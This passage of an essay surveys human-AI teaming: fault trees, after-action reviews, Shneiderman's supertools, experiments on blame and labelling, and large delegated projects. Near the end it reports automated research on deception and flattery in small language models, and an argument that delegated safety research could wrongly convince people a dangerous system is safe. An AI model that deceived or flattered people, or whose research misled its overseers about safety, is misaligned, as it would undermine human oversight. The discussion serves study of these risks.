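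After the flight, the system converts the joint activity graph into a fault tree. A fault tree starts with something that went wrong and traces it back through the events that could have caused it. Suppose the aircraft came too close to a balloon. The system may have failed to identify the balloon, underestimated the risk, or made a bad plan from a correct estimate. If any one of these faults is enough to cause the problem and they occur independently, the chance of failure is:

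P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

With invented chances of 2, 3 and 1 per cent for the three faults, the combined chance is about 5.9 per cent. Halving the error in the risk estimate, the largest of the three, would lower it to about 4.4 per cent. A calculation like this could help the partners decide what to practise, although Dey and colleagues do not publish one.

The assumption of independence is doubtful in a team, because a pilot who sees the machine's mistaken label may accept it and make the same error. The tree can also miss a failure that occurs between tasks. If the pilot believes the machine is watching the balloons while the machine has assigned that job to the pilot, the tree will show that a balloon estimate was missing, but it will show the misunderstanding only if the handover is itself a step in the graph.

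### The after-action review

The partners then discuss the flight. The co-performer speaks by filling prewritten sentence templates with material from a self-organising map, which places similar past decisions and outcomes close together. The system's estimate of the pilot's trust also affects which subjects it raises and how it words them.

Davis and Schleisman (2024), in *Integrating Episodic and Semantic Memory in Machine Teammates*, explain how such a map learns. Each cell holds a list of numbers that represents a typical case. When a new case arrives, the system finds the cell that resembles it most and adjusts that cell and its neighbours:

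new value = old value + rate × (value in the new case − old value)

Suppose a cell has the values 0.2 for distance from balloons and 0.8 for time spent near areas of interest, and a new flight scores 0.6 and 0.4. At a rate of 0.5, the cell's values change to 0.4 and 0.6. The values of neighbouring cells change by smaller amounts. After thousands of flights, cautious and bold flights gather in different parts of the map.

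In a review, the co-performer could use the map to show the pilot that flights which spent longer near the areas of interest also came closer to balloons. If the pilot objects to a decision, the system can store the objection at the matching place on the map and take it into account in similar cases. A conversation alone would not keep this record. But the map compares flights only on the features it contains, and the templates cover only the questions their writer foresaw.

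Some evidence suggests that structured reviews help people judge an AI system. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, argue that people need to locate a system's faults, not just know its overall score, before they can decide when to rely on it. In experiments by their group at Oregon State University, people who followed a structured review found more of an AI's reasoning flaws and raised fewer false alarms than people who did not. This supports holding a review, but the participants were assessing an AI rather than discussing shared work with it, and the experiments provide little evidence about templates or maps.

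### When the commander cannot be reached

So far the person has been available to answer questions. In the slides, Dey and colleagues consider a machine that has lost contact with its commander and must choose between objective A, which it can achieve without complications, and objective B, which involves facing a hazard. The choice depends on what the commander wants from the mission and what losses would be acceptable.

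Soldiers deal with this through commander's intent, an understanding of the purpose behind their orders that lets them act sensibly when a plan no longer fits. Military writers use the term self-synchronisation for units coordinating this way without direction from above. Dey and colleagues doubt that a list of explicit goals and constraints could give a machine the same ability, because situations the list does not cover are almost certain to arise.

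They propose instead to estimate how the commander's concepts relate to one another. They begin with conceptual pacts, agreements about wording like those people reach when they describe tangram puzzle figures to each other. These pacts help establish what a commander means by phrases such as "acceptable losses". The system then places cases on a map where distance represents difference in meaning, so it can measure how close a new case is to the commander's idea of a successful mission. This produces a "synthetic commander" that the machine can consult in the field.

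Dey and colleagues tested this on a medical task, dividing heart disease into more specific diagnoses. They created three synthetic sets of commander's intent and report that the system's choices agreed with them about 98 per cent of the time. This suggests that the method can recover consistent preferences when researchers have built them into the data.

The figure is hard to interpret beyond that, because the slides do not give the dataset, the number of cases or any simpler method for comparison. If 95 of 100 patients would get the same diagnosis under all three sets of intent, a program that could not tell the sets apart might still get those 95 right. Correct guesses on three of the other five would bring it to 98 per cent. Agreement on the cases where the sets lead to different diagnoses would be much more informative.

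The test also doesn't cover the situation that motivated it. A synthetic commander's judgments never change, and diagnosis doesn't involve deciding whether to risk an aircraft. Commanders are also likely to be out of contact when something unfamiliar is happening, which is when past examples help least. A stronger test would ask real commanders to decide a range of cases, keep one type of situation out of the training data, and compare the system's predictions for that type with those of deputies who know the commanders well.

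### Evidence since 2023

The abstract of the 2023 paper mentions demonstrations in simulated crises and during the pandemic, and experimental results that support the methods, but the paper contains no measurements of performance. Its conclusion describes human-subject research planned for the following months to test whether the system could build and repair trust and make teams work better.

Eric Davis, the senior researcher on the Galois project, and the cognitive scientist Katrina Schleisman did not include those tests in their follow-up paper. They gave the system an episodic memory, which keeps individual events with their time and place. Most neural networks do not retain their training examples in this form. Davis and Schleisman also wanted the machine to use its idle time between tasks to look for patterns in past events and simulate future ones.

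The data came from simulated helicopter ambulance flights, cut into 120-second episodes. The system described each episode by its average heading error and by how unsteady the speed, acceleration, heading and roll were. These descriptions could be useful in a review. For example, large heading errors that looked like poor flying tended to occur when there was an obstacle and the pilot correctly turned away to keep the legal distance.

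The system also learned to predict the effects of training. If an exercise moves a performer from the kind of flying in group 8 to the kind in group 15, the system stores that change and can predict it the next time. Davis and Schleisman trained the model on 100,000 of more than 941,000 flights, sorted them into 50 groups, and randomly assigned invented exercises that improved some skills and sometimes weakened others. In 1,000 simulated courses of 50 flights each, the system's prediction was on average less than one cell away from the actual result on the map. A group covered about 33 cells on average, so most predictions probably fell in the right group. The calculations took 8 to 79 seconds on one core of a laptop processor.

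This is better evidence than the heart-disease figure, because the paper gives the data, the procedure and the size of the error. It shows that the memory works as software. But the researchers had defined the effect of each exercise, so the system was learning their rules. No pilot trained with it, and real pilots get tired, forget, and respond differently to the same exercise.

Galois' research page, *Human-Machine Teaming*, describes a tool for predicting illegal fishing around the Galápagos and a project for a cockpit teammate that adapts its warnings to each pilot, but gives no test results for either. Davis has left the company and, according to his DARPA staff profile, *Eric Davis*, became a programme manager at the agency in February 2024.

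He still argues for the same goal there. ClearanceJobs, a US site about security-cleared work, reports a talk in which Davis called current AI "the perpetual junior colleague", quick and well informed but poor at adapting to the people around it. He also cited research in which AI systems with some emotional ability outperformed more accurate systems that lacked it, because people worked better with them. The article does not identify that research, so it cannot substitute for the missing Galois tests.

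Davis's current programme takes a more cautious approach to command. Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for AI-Driven Tactical Decision Support (DISCORD Program)* (2026) describes a 24-month effort to generate varied tactical options from simulations and live sensor data. Commanders would check the options and use their own judgement to choose between A and B, a choice the synthetic commander was supposed to make in their absence. DARPA was still inviting proposals in the summer of 2026.

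Another DARPA programme, *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, may make teams easier to test by using generative AI to simulate a variety of human teammates. Researchers could then measure how many tasks a team completes against a baseline and how the AI adapts. They could also find faults cheaply before recruiting pilots. The simulations would share the synthetic commander's weakness, though, if the simulated people were more consistent than real ones.

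### What a language model would replace

Dey and colleagues' 2023 choice of templates over large language models is now the most dated part of their design. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* shows the alternative of using large language models.

This 2025 paper describes a system in which a person plays the video game Minecraft with a software agent, then replays the episode and asks a language model about it. The model works from a record of the game and of the agent's decision-making, so the person can ask questions that nobody has written a template for.

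An agent could also take over much of the work of assembling the graph. Current agents can read a function's documentation, choose suitable tools and write a missing step, so engineers would not have to label everything by hand. A pilot could state the goal in an ordinary sentence.

The structure around these parts is still worth keeping. A template can only report what is in the record, but a language model can give a fluent explanation that does not match what happened. The pilot could check that explanation against a joint activity graph and a log of each step. Type and semantic labels would still catch an altitude in feet being passed to a function that takes metres.

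Reviews of work with language models also have to cover where the goal came from, which is taken as given in a fault tree. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) introduces a tool that shows people what an AI contributed to the goals of their joint work. In a study of five pairs of people, each person planned a trip with a language model and also with their human partner, then used the tool to review their conversations with the model. In the airspace example, such a review might show that the machine suggested one of the areas of interest and the pilot went along with it.

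Predicting how well a particular pair will work together is still difficult. Davis said in the talk, "You can't pretrain relationships." An agent can keep notes on its partner, which partly answers the complaint that language models do not know the person they are helping. But to predict their joint results, it also needs experience working with that person and a measure of how the person does alone.

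A better language model could probably infer more from written orders and past messages than a map of diagnoses can, but it would not solve the problem of the absent commander either, because nobody would be there to correct a plausible mistake. As a precaution, the team can agree in advance which decisions the machine may make alone, and have it prefer actions that people can undo. If the hospital's engineer were out of reach when the late appointments appeared, the agent could pause its own part of the load and wait, but it should not delete the old database.

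## The case for building better tools instead

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, left executive functions with people, whereas the Galois researchers wanted to give a machine its own. An engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, he wanted to make people better at understanding and solving complicated problems. He doubted that a lack of intelligence held them back. He thought better equipment and methods could increase their effectiveness as much as their ability to travel had increased since the days of horses and sailing boats.

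Engelbart argued that designers had to improve a whole system, not just the equipment. The system included a person, the language in which that person thinks about the work, the artefacts and methods they use, and their training in all of these. He imagined a typewriter that printed specially coded characters and had a pen-like attachment that could read a line of them for the machine to retype. At first it would only save retyping. But a writer who could copy text easily could put down ideas in any order, build a second draft from pieces of the first, and keep files that had been too much trouble before. One new artefact would change the methods, and the new methods would make further artefacts worth having. The choice of what to do next, which Engelbart called the "executive capability", came from habit, rules of thumb and intuition.

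In one of Engelbart's examples, an architect designs a building on a three-foot screen. The computer draws each view on request and works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about it. Tong traces the idea of AI as a tool to Engelbart and the idea of AI as a teammate to Licklider, but their views overlapped. Licklider also had people set the goals, and Engelbart gave the architect's computer a human role by calling it a "clerk".

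### High automation with high human control

The best-known modern defence of tools is Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He starts by criticising the ten-level automation scale, which Johnson and colleagues rejected for a different reason. The scale runs from full human control to full automation, so designers who use it assume that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman treats them as two separate dimensions. A phone camera, for example, automates a lot by setting the focus and exposure and correcting for shaking hands, but the photographer still previews the picture and can touch the screen to move the focus from a bush to the person behind it.

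Shneiderman wants high levels of both human control and automation for complicated tasks in varying circumstances. Clocks and mousetraps have little of either. High automation with little human control suits jobs that leave no time for a decision, such as inflating an airbag, while people want mostly manual control of activities they hope to master themselves, such as playing the piano.

Automation and human control can each go too far. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, calls these failures over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes. The software relied on a single sensor. The manual did not mention the software, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes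 that a machine could prevent. Aircraft designers guard against one such mistake by locking the reverse thrusters until a landing-gear sensor detects that the plane is on the ground.

Shneiderman calls a system with high levels of both human control and automation a "supertool". Tong quotes him urging designers to stop portraying "intelligent autonomous teammates" and to describe "powerful tool-like appliances" instead. These appliances can be much more sophisticated than household ones, and some of them learn. Shneiderman also rejects Coactive Design by name, writing that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners".

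### Four designs for a pain pump

Shneiderman works through the framework with a device that gives pain medicine to patients after surgery.

| Design | Human control | Automation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple drip | Low | Low | The patient gets a fixed amount at regular times |
| Automatic dosing | Low | High | The machine varies the dose by time of day, activity and sensor readings |
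| Hand trigger | High | Low | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within preset limits |
| Supertool | High | High | The patient squeezes the trigger, and the machine chooses a safe dose and explains its limits |

A serious weakness of automatic dosing is that its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The hand trigger lets the patient signal pain but creates a risk of overdose. Designers therefore add a lockout between doses, typically of 6 to 10 minutes, and limit the total dose over one to four hours. A 10-minute lockout allows at most six doses an hour, however often the patient squeezes. The supertool keeps the trigger and uses sensors and machine learning to fit the dose to the patient and the disease. A control centre at the hospital monitors hundreds of pumps, deals with failures and collects data for the next version.

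The example shows that automation can leave the decision with the person who has the relevant knowledge. But the supertool may not give the patient as much control as the hand trigger does. The patient decides when to ask, but the machine now sets the dose, and the hospital supervises both. "High human control" could describe the patient's position or the hospital's. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they have them, two designers could put the same pump in different parts of the framework.

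In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, a review of the debate, McCarthy (2024) reports that critics also consider cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots too simple to test the framework. Their reason is that the case for teammates concerns mentally demanding work with many things happening at once.

One of Shneiderman's examples is also out of date. He wrote that the notion of full car autonomy was "giving way to a human-centered approach", but Waymo now runs driverless taxis, although its remote staff somewhat resemble the regional control centres he expected. His framework can accommodate this change, since he allowed that computers could take over more of a task as its circumstances became more standardised. But this means a high level of human control may be only a stage in a technology's development.

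### Can a machine share a goal?

The deepest objection to AI teammates is that a machine has no stake in the result. In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots were unlikely to succeed as teammates, and McCarthy lists their requirements for a teammate. Teammates must share a goal and a mental model of the work, know and fulfil their roles, and trust one another. They must also see their interdependence as good and put the group's needs before their own. The last requirement is particularly hard for a machine, because it has no needs of its own to put second. When an engineer gives up an evening for the database switch, the others learn something about how much the engineer cares, but the agent gives up nothing by working late.

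Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, make a more political argument. They describe the machine as heteronomous, meaning that someone else sets its ends, though it may have considerable freedom in how it pursues them. Whoever sets those ends may have different interests from the people who work with the machine. Most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employers, so Robbins and colleagues regard AI at work as "primarily an extension of capital, not of labor". If the hospital's managers used the agent's records to decide whether they still needed the analyst, the analyst might be helping to abolish their own job by helping the agent to learn.

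Advocates of AI teammates reply that Groom and Nass set the standard too high. McCarthy cites functional definitions, under which an AI system can be a teammate if it makes decisions or acts within its own area, responds to new problems, and can coordinate and cooperate. An observer can check these criteria without knowing whether the system wants anything.

Some advocates also compare AI systems with working animals. A dog that searches for explosives and its handler depend on each other, even though the dog doesn't know what a bomb is for. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands humanlike understanding, but it does little to counter the point about stakes, because a dog wants its reward and can get hurt.

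The functional definitions are enough for a designer to decide what an agent should report and when it should ask for help. They do not answer the objection from Robbins and colleagues, because a system could coordinate very well with the analyst while serving somebody else. Human employees also pursue goals that others set, but they can object or resign.

### What the word suggests to users

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks it is a mistake to call AI a "partner" because the word makes people think of it as human. In *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM, he explains that people must consider a human partner's feelings, while only a machine's answers matter. He worries about both overreliance and underreliance on AI, which he says has had too much influence on some criminal sentences and too little on some doctors.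 He accepts the term "symbiotic relationship", but seems to mean only that AI provides valuable input that people should not trust blindly. This is much less than the mutual dependence of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

Calling an agent a "teammate" can lead users to expect too much of it. When a colleague spots one duplicate patient record, an analyst can reasonably expect that colleague to spot similar ones, remember the conversation next week, and speak up when confused. An agent might spot similar records but forget the conversation and stay silent when confused. Shneiderman adds that the word also misleads designers, by encouraging them to imitate people instead of using what computers do better. McCarthy also quotes Sarkar, who pointed out in 2023 that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration". But unlike a hammer, an agent exporting a database makes many choices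 about what to do next.

Shneiderman's example of a misleading name is Tesla's Autopilot, which suggests that the car can do more than it can. Tesla warned that drivers had to supervise it, but critics thought the name encouraged drivers to pay less attention. In its report on a fatal crash in 2016, which Shneiderman cites, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised automation introduced "because we can". The example supports the general point about names, but "Autopilot" is the name of a tool, so avoiding the word "teammate" does not make a description accurate.

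McCarthy's review gives two further replies to critics. The first is that they confuse a teammate *of* humans with a *human* teammate. An advocate can want an AI system that cooperates on interdependent work without wanting it to resemble a person. The second is that people readily attribute minds and intentions to machines, and are polite even to basic computer interfaces. McCarthy therefore advises designers to assume that users will see an intelligent system as a teammate, whatever its makers call it. If so, changing the word would help less than critics hope. It would also be unwise to encourage this tendency unless the system can do what users expect of a teammate.

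### Who answers for a mistake

A hospital can retrain, discipline or dismiss an engineer, but these sanctions wouldn't work on an agent. Critics fear that people who see the agent as a teammate will let it take part of the blame, so that nobody feels fully responsible. One manager told researchers that when an AI system makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Shneiderman thinks clear human responsibility also leads to better designs, with detailed audit trails and consistent feedback about what the machine is doing.

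The natural reply is to name a person responsible for each part of the work. The engineer could be responsible for the export and the load, and the analyst for the merged records, regardless of what the agent contributed. Human teams already share work without sharing responsibility equally. The arrangement is fair only if each named person has the time to check the agent's work and the power to stop it.

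People may also be less ready to blame the machine than critics fear. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. In the first, 302 people imagined processing bank loans with either an AI system or a human colleague, then learning that the team had discriminated against applicants, without being told who had caused the harm. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 48 on average, compared with 41 for people with a human partner. Across the four experiments the gap ranged from 7 to 14 points, and it also appeared when participants judged somebody else. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human partner, which helped to explain the difference.

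These experiments compared partners without testing different labels for the AI, so they do not show whether calling it a tool would have changed the answers. They also suggest a different danger, that a named engineer could be blamed for an error they had no real chance to catch. Participants assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI, even though they had no evidence that the human had caused the harm.

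Calling an AI system a tool does not stop people from holding it partly responsible. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, participants judged drivers who had consulted a navigation aid. They insisted that AI assistants were just tools, but still held the assistants partly responsible for how the drive turned out, more so when it went well. They did not hold the aid responsible when it had no AI.

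### Experiments that change the label

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper from Boston University and the research institute of the consulting firm BCG, is the most detailed test of describing AI as a colleague rather than a tool. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23 per cent of whom said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. About a week later, the managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing planted errors. Wiles and colleagues told one group that the drafts came from an AI tool, another that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex. They analysed the results for 813 managers.

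They scored the managers on two things, precision (how many of the flagged passages were real errors) and recall (how many of the real errors the manager flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of documents has ten errors and a manager flags eight passages, four of them correctly. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4, and F1 is about 0.44.

Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The average F1 score differed by only 0.004 between the AI employee and AI tool groups. The results were different among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

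| Outcome in that subgroup | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | about 72% |
| Share of accountability given to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share given to the AI system | 19% | about 27% |

As critics predict, the managers checked less well and felt less responsible. They did not check worse when they thought a human employee had written the drafts, so the word "employee" alone was not the cause. The extra requests for review are harder to interpret. Managers who had missed more than half the errors earned a reward for requesting review, and those who had caught most of them lost money for it, so the managers who had done badly may simply have been right to ask.

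The subgroup was small, with about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label, if it made up the same share of the final sample as of the survey. Wiles and colleagues also didn't choose at random which organisations put agents on their charts, so some other feature of those workplaces might explain the result. They found no sign that company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained it.

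The experiment also changed more than the label. According to its advance registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, only the "framing of the assistant" would differ, but that framing included a history. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents themselves with its help. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had worked for them for six months and had drafted the documents. People might reasonably check a familiar subordinate less closely than a new program.

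Another experiment suggests the same. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes a study in which 400 people screened venture-capital investments with an AI presented as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. According to the study's title, the teammate version led to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group.

The verbs used to describe an AI may matter as well as the nouns. Technology companies often make an AI the subject of a sentence, as in Google's claim that "Gemini can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports that such wording affects how people assign responsibility. An organisation could therefore ban the word "teammate" and still create a similar impression.

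Together, the experiments justify some caution about the label, mainly in workplaces where it corresponds to a formal role. Wiles and colleagues suggest assigning each agent a human who is ultimately responsible for its work, and setting review standards so that managers cannot rely on a second review in place of their own effort. They do not recommend abandoning AI employees.

### How designers choose between the roles

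Designers often decide whether an AI system will be a tool or a teammate before any user sees how it is labelled. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt, Flechais and colleagues, presented April 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about their decisions to use language models. The interviewers did not mention tools or teammates, but the distinction emerged from the answers, and they interviewed 15 of the participants again to refine it.

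Participants were usually comfortable with a model as a tool that made suggestions while a person decided. Teams could build in explicit checks, and they attributed failures to the tool's limits or to misuse. Participants hesitated when a model was meant to contribute to the reasoning as a teammate. One user-experience researcher said that with a collaborator "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams narrowed the model's task or added reviews until it was more like a tool. Others gave up on a model that might have improved performance because they could not make its role clear.

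An AI teammate was welcome in brainstorming and early design work, where the output was provisional. A software engineer compared using one to trying out ideas with another engineer, but said the final reasoning still had to be your own.

The study is good evidence of what worries people who build these systems, but not of whether their worries are correct. Part of the result also follows from how Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a teammate, as a system with "shared or ambiguous agency", because responsibility is hard to assign almost by definition when it is unclear who acts. An agent with a defined role and a named supervisor could be a teammate in Coactive Design's sense and still satisfy most of the participants. The brainstorming partners they had used successfully were already close to this kind of agent.

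### Disagreements about words and about behaviour

Some of this dispute would disappear if people stopped using the words "tool" and "teammate". McCarthy describes researchers who avoid both, speak of joint activity, and measure how well the people and machines perform together. If the hospital only renamed its agent a "migration tool", that would deal with much of Etzioni's objection, but the analyst would still need to see sample pairs before a merge. Shneiderman would probably approve of a screen that shows them, because he wants people using a supertool to "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution", a phrase McCarthy quotes from his work with Mica Endsley. Shneiderman's other design rules, such as visible status, feedback on every action and reversible steps, overlap heavily with observability and directability in Coactive Design.

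Other differences go beyond naming. Advocates of teammates want an agent to take the initiative, while a supertool leaves the person to choose and start an action. On the night of the switch, a supertool would display the state of every clinic, and the engineer would have to notice the one whose appointments were an hour late. A teammate would interrupt the engineer to point it out. The interruption helps if the agent is right about what matters, but a mistaken one wastes the engineer's attention when it is most needed.

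The two sides also disagree about adaptation. An agent that learned which faults the engineer cared about might interrupt less often, but the engineer would find it harder to know what its silence meant. Shneiderman puts predictability first and would keep the rules for alerts fixed unless the engineer changed them. The hospital could compare the two designs in rehearsals, using the same planted faults and the same name on the screen. It could measure how many faults the engineer caught with each design, how long that took, and how many interruptions were unnecessary.

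## The case for delegating whole tasks to AI

Both designs keep the engineer at work on the night of the switch, whether the agent interrupts the engineer or leaves them to read a screen. Advocates of delegation would send the engineer home and have the staff inspect the finished database in the morning. They argue that people should set goals and check results, and that close partnership makes sense only while an AI system still needs human help.

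Much of the case for delegating whole tasks to AI is that human time is scarce. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe progress in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) as "bottlenecked by human researchers". They had AI agents work on an alignment problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. After 800 hours of combined work, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000, the agents scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on the correct answers. Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is "already practical".

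The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that wants to automate all work, argued in a 2025 essay, *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, that AI that replaces workers would probably be more competitive in the long run than AI that assists them. They accept that AI that assists workers may do well for a while.

### How long a partnership lasts

This would not have shocked Licklider. He conceded that machines would dominate intellectual work in the distant future, partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, but he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. He based his guess of 15 years on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. The best geometry program of his day proved theorems about as fast as Brooklyn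 high school students and made similar mistakes.

He also wrote that symbiosis, a close association with the computer, is unnecessary if the user can think a problem through in advance. Much of the disagreement about delegation is over how many problems users can think through in advance.

Chess is the usual precedent for expecting the period of human–computer teamwork to be short. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' method of working with the computers, which made up for their weaker chess.

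People called these partnerships centaurs, and their advantage did not last. Chess programs became so strong that a person who overrules one now usually makes its play worse. In a February 2026 interview with the New York Times, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that programmers were in their own centaur phase and that it might be very brief.

The chess precedent is good evidence that a person's contribution can fall to zero when a task has a fixed goal. The rules of chess define winning, but a hospital has to decide what counts as a good database.

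### What people did in three projects

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he brought together two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One of Claude's suggestions was to chain a construction called a theta lift √X times for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand lifts.

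Observers disagree about how much Alpöge's contribution mattered. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the process "deeply collaborative" and believes current AI could not have done it alone. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes the human role as "judicious and patient prompting". Alpöge's own account fits Marcus's description better for the early stages and Häggström's for the late ones. Nobody has reported giving the same model to a less gifted mathematician, so there is no measure of what his guidance added.

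The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran it through two independently written checkers and found no errors. He also reproduced the five final theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explained why they express the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. A proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that it expresses the intended hypothesis.

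In September, OpenAI had solved another famous problem with much less mathematical guidance. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that a fluid obeying them can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even when it starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and that converting it to Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

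OpenAI's staff acted more like research managers than co-authors. They chose the problems after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them, and asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems, and gave them the new solution to build on. Later they used another AI system to collect the best insights from each group and share them with the others. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, more than eight a second, so no person could have followed the conversation, let alone taken part as a teammate.

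The third project was a rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. He estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that rewriting the 535,496 lines would have taken a small team a year. He finished in 11 days by supervising a pre-release Claude model.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, which produced a written guide for the other agents. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it and at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and none of the writer's reasoning. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to overwrite one another's work, so he had Claude change their instructions. For most of the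 11 days, he read outputs and looked for problems. When he found one, he generally corrected the process that had produced the bad code and let the agents redo the code.

Sumner could work this way because Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, written in a language that did not depend on Zig. The old program also defined nearly everything the new one should do, and few projects start with such a complete specification.

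People at AI companies chose to publish these successes, and Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun. OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium Prize problem, and more than half of their output went to work other than Navier–Stokes. The projects show that people can delegate very large and difficult pieces of work, but they are a poor guide to how often an attempt succeeds.

### Work that nobody can test

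In all three projects, the work could be checked without relying on the agents' own claims. Marcus thinks this limits the lesson to mathematics and a few similar fields, and compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, which did not lead to much outside chess. Mowshowitz quotes a darker prediction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of dangers from advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Marcus and Yudkowsky both consider testing decisive, but they disagree about how much work can be tested.

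Research on AI safety includes some work that a test can score and some that no test can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery of the user's opinions. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score, and tried again. The score for each test was:

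Share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over several tests, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 0.8 of the gap on one test and 0.2 on another gives 0.4, and making no progress on just one of them gives zero.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas,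 while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the ability to make many attempts is also an advantage of delegation, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and can keep trying.

Other safety problems have no such score. Chen and colleagues mention one example, finding out what a model knows but does not report. A person has to judge the agents' work on these problems and may miss their mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that delegated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public tests partly to avoid this problem.

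### Setting the goal and reviewing the result

Advocates can accept all this and reply that delegation moves interdependence to the start and end of the job. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The choice of tests matters because when the agents optimised for only one, their methods did not work more generally.

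Mathematicians have begun to describe their future in similar terms. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Terence Tao's argument that mathematics should put less emphasis on generating proofs and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing them. Much still needs explaining. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

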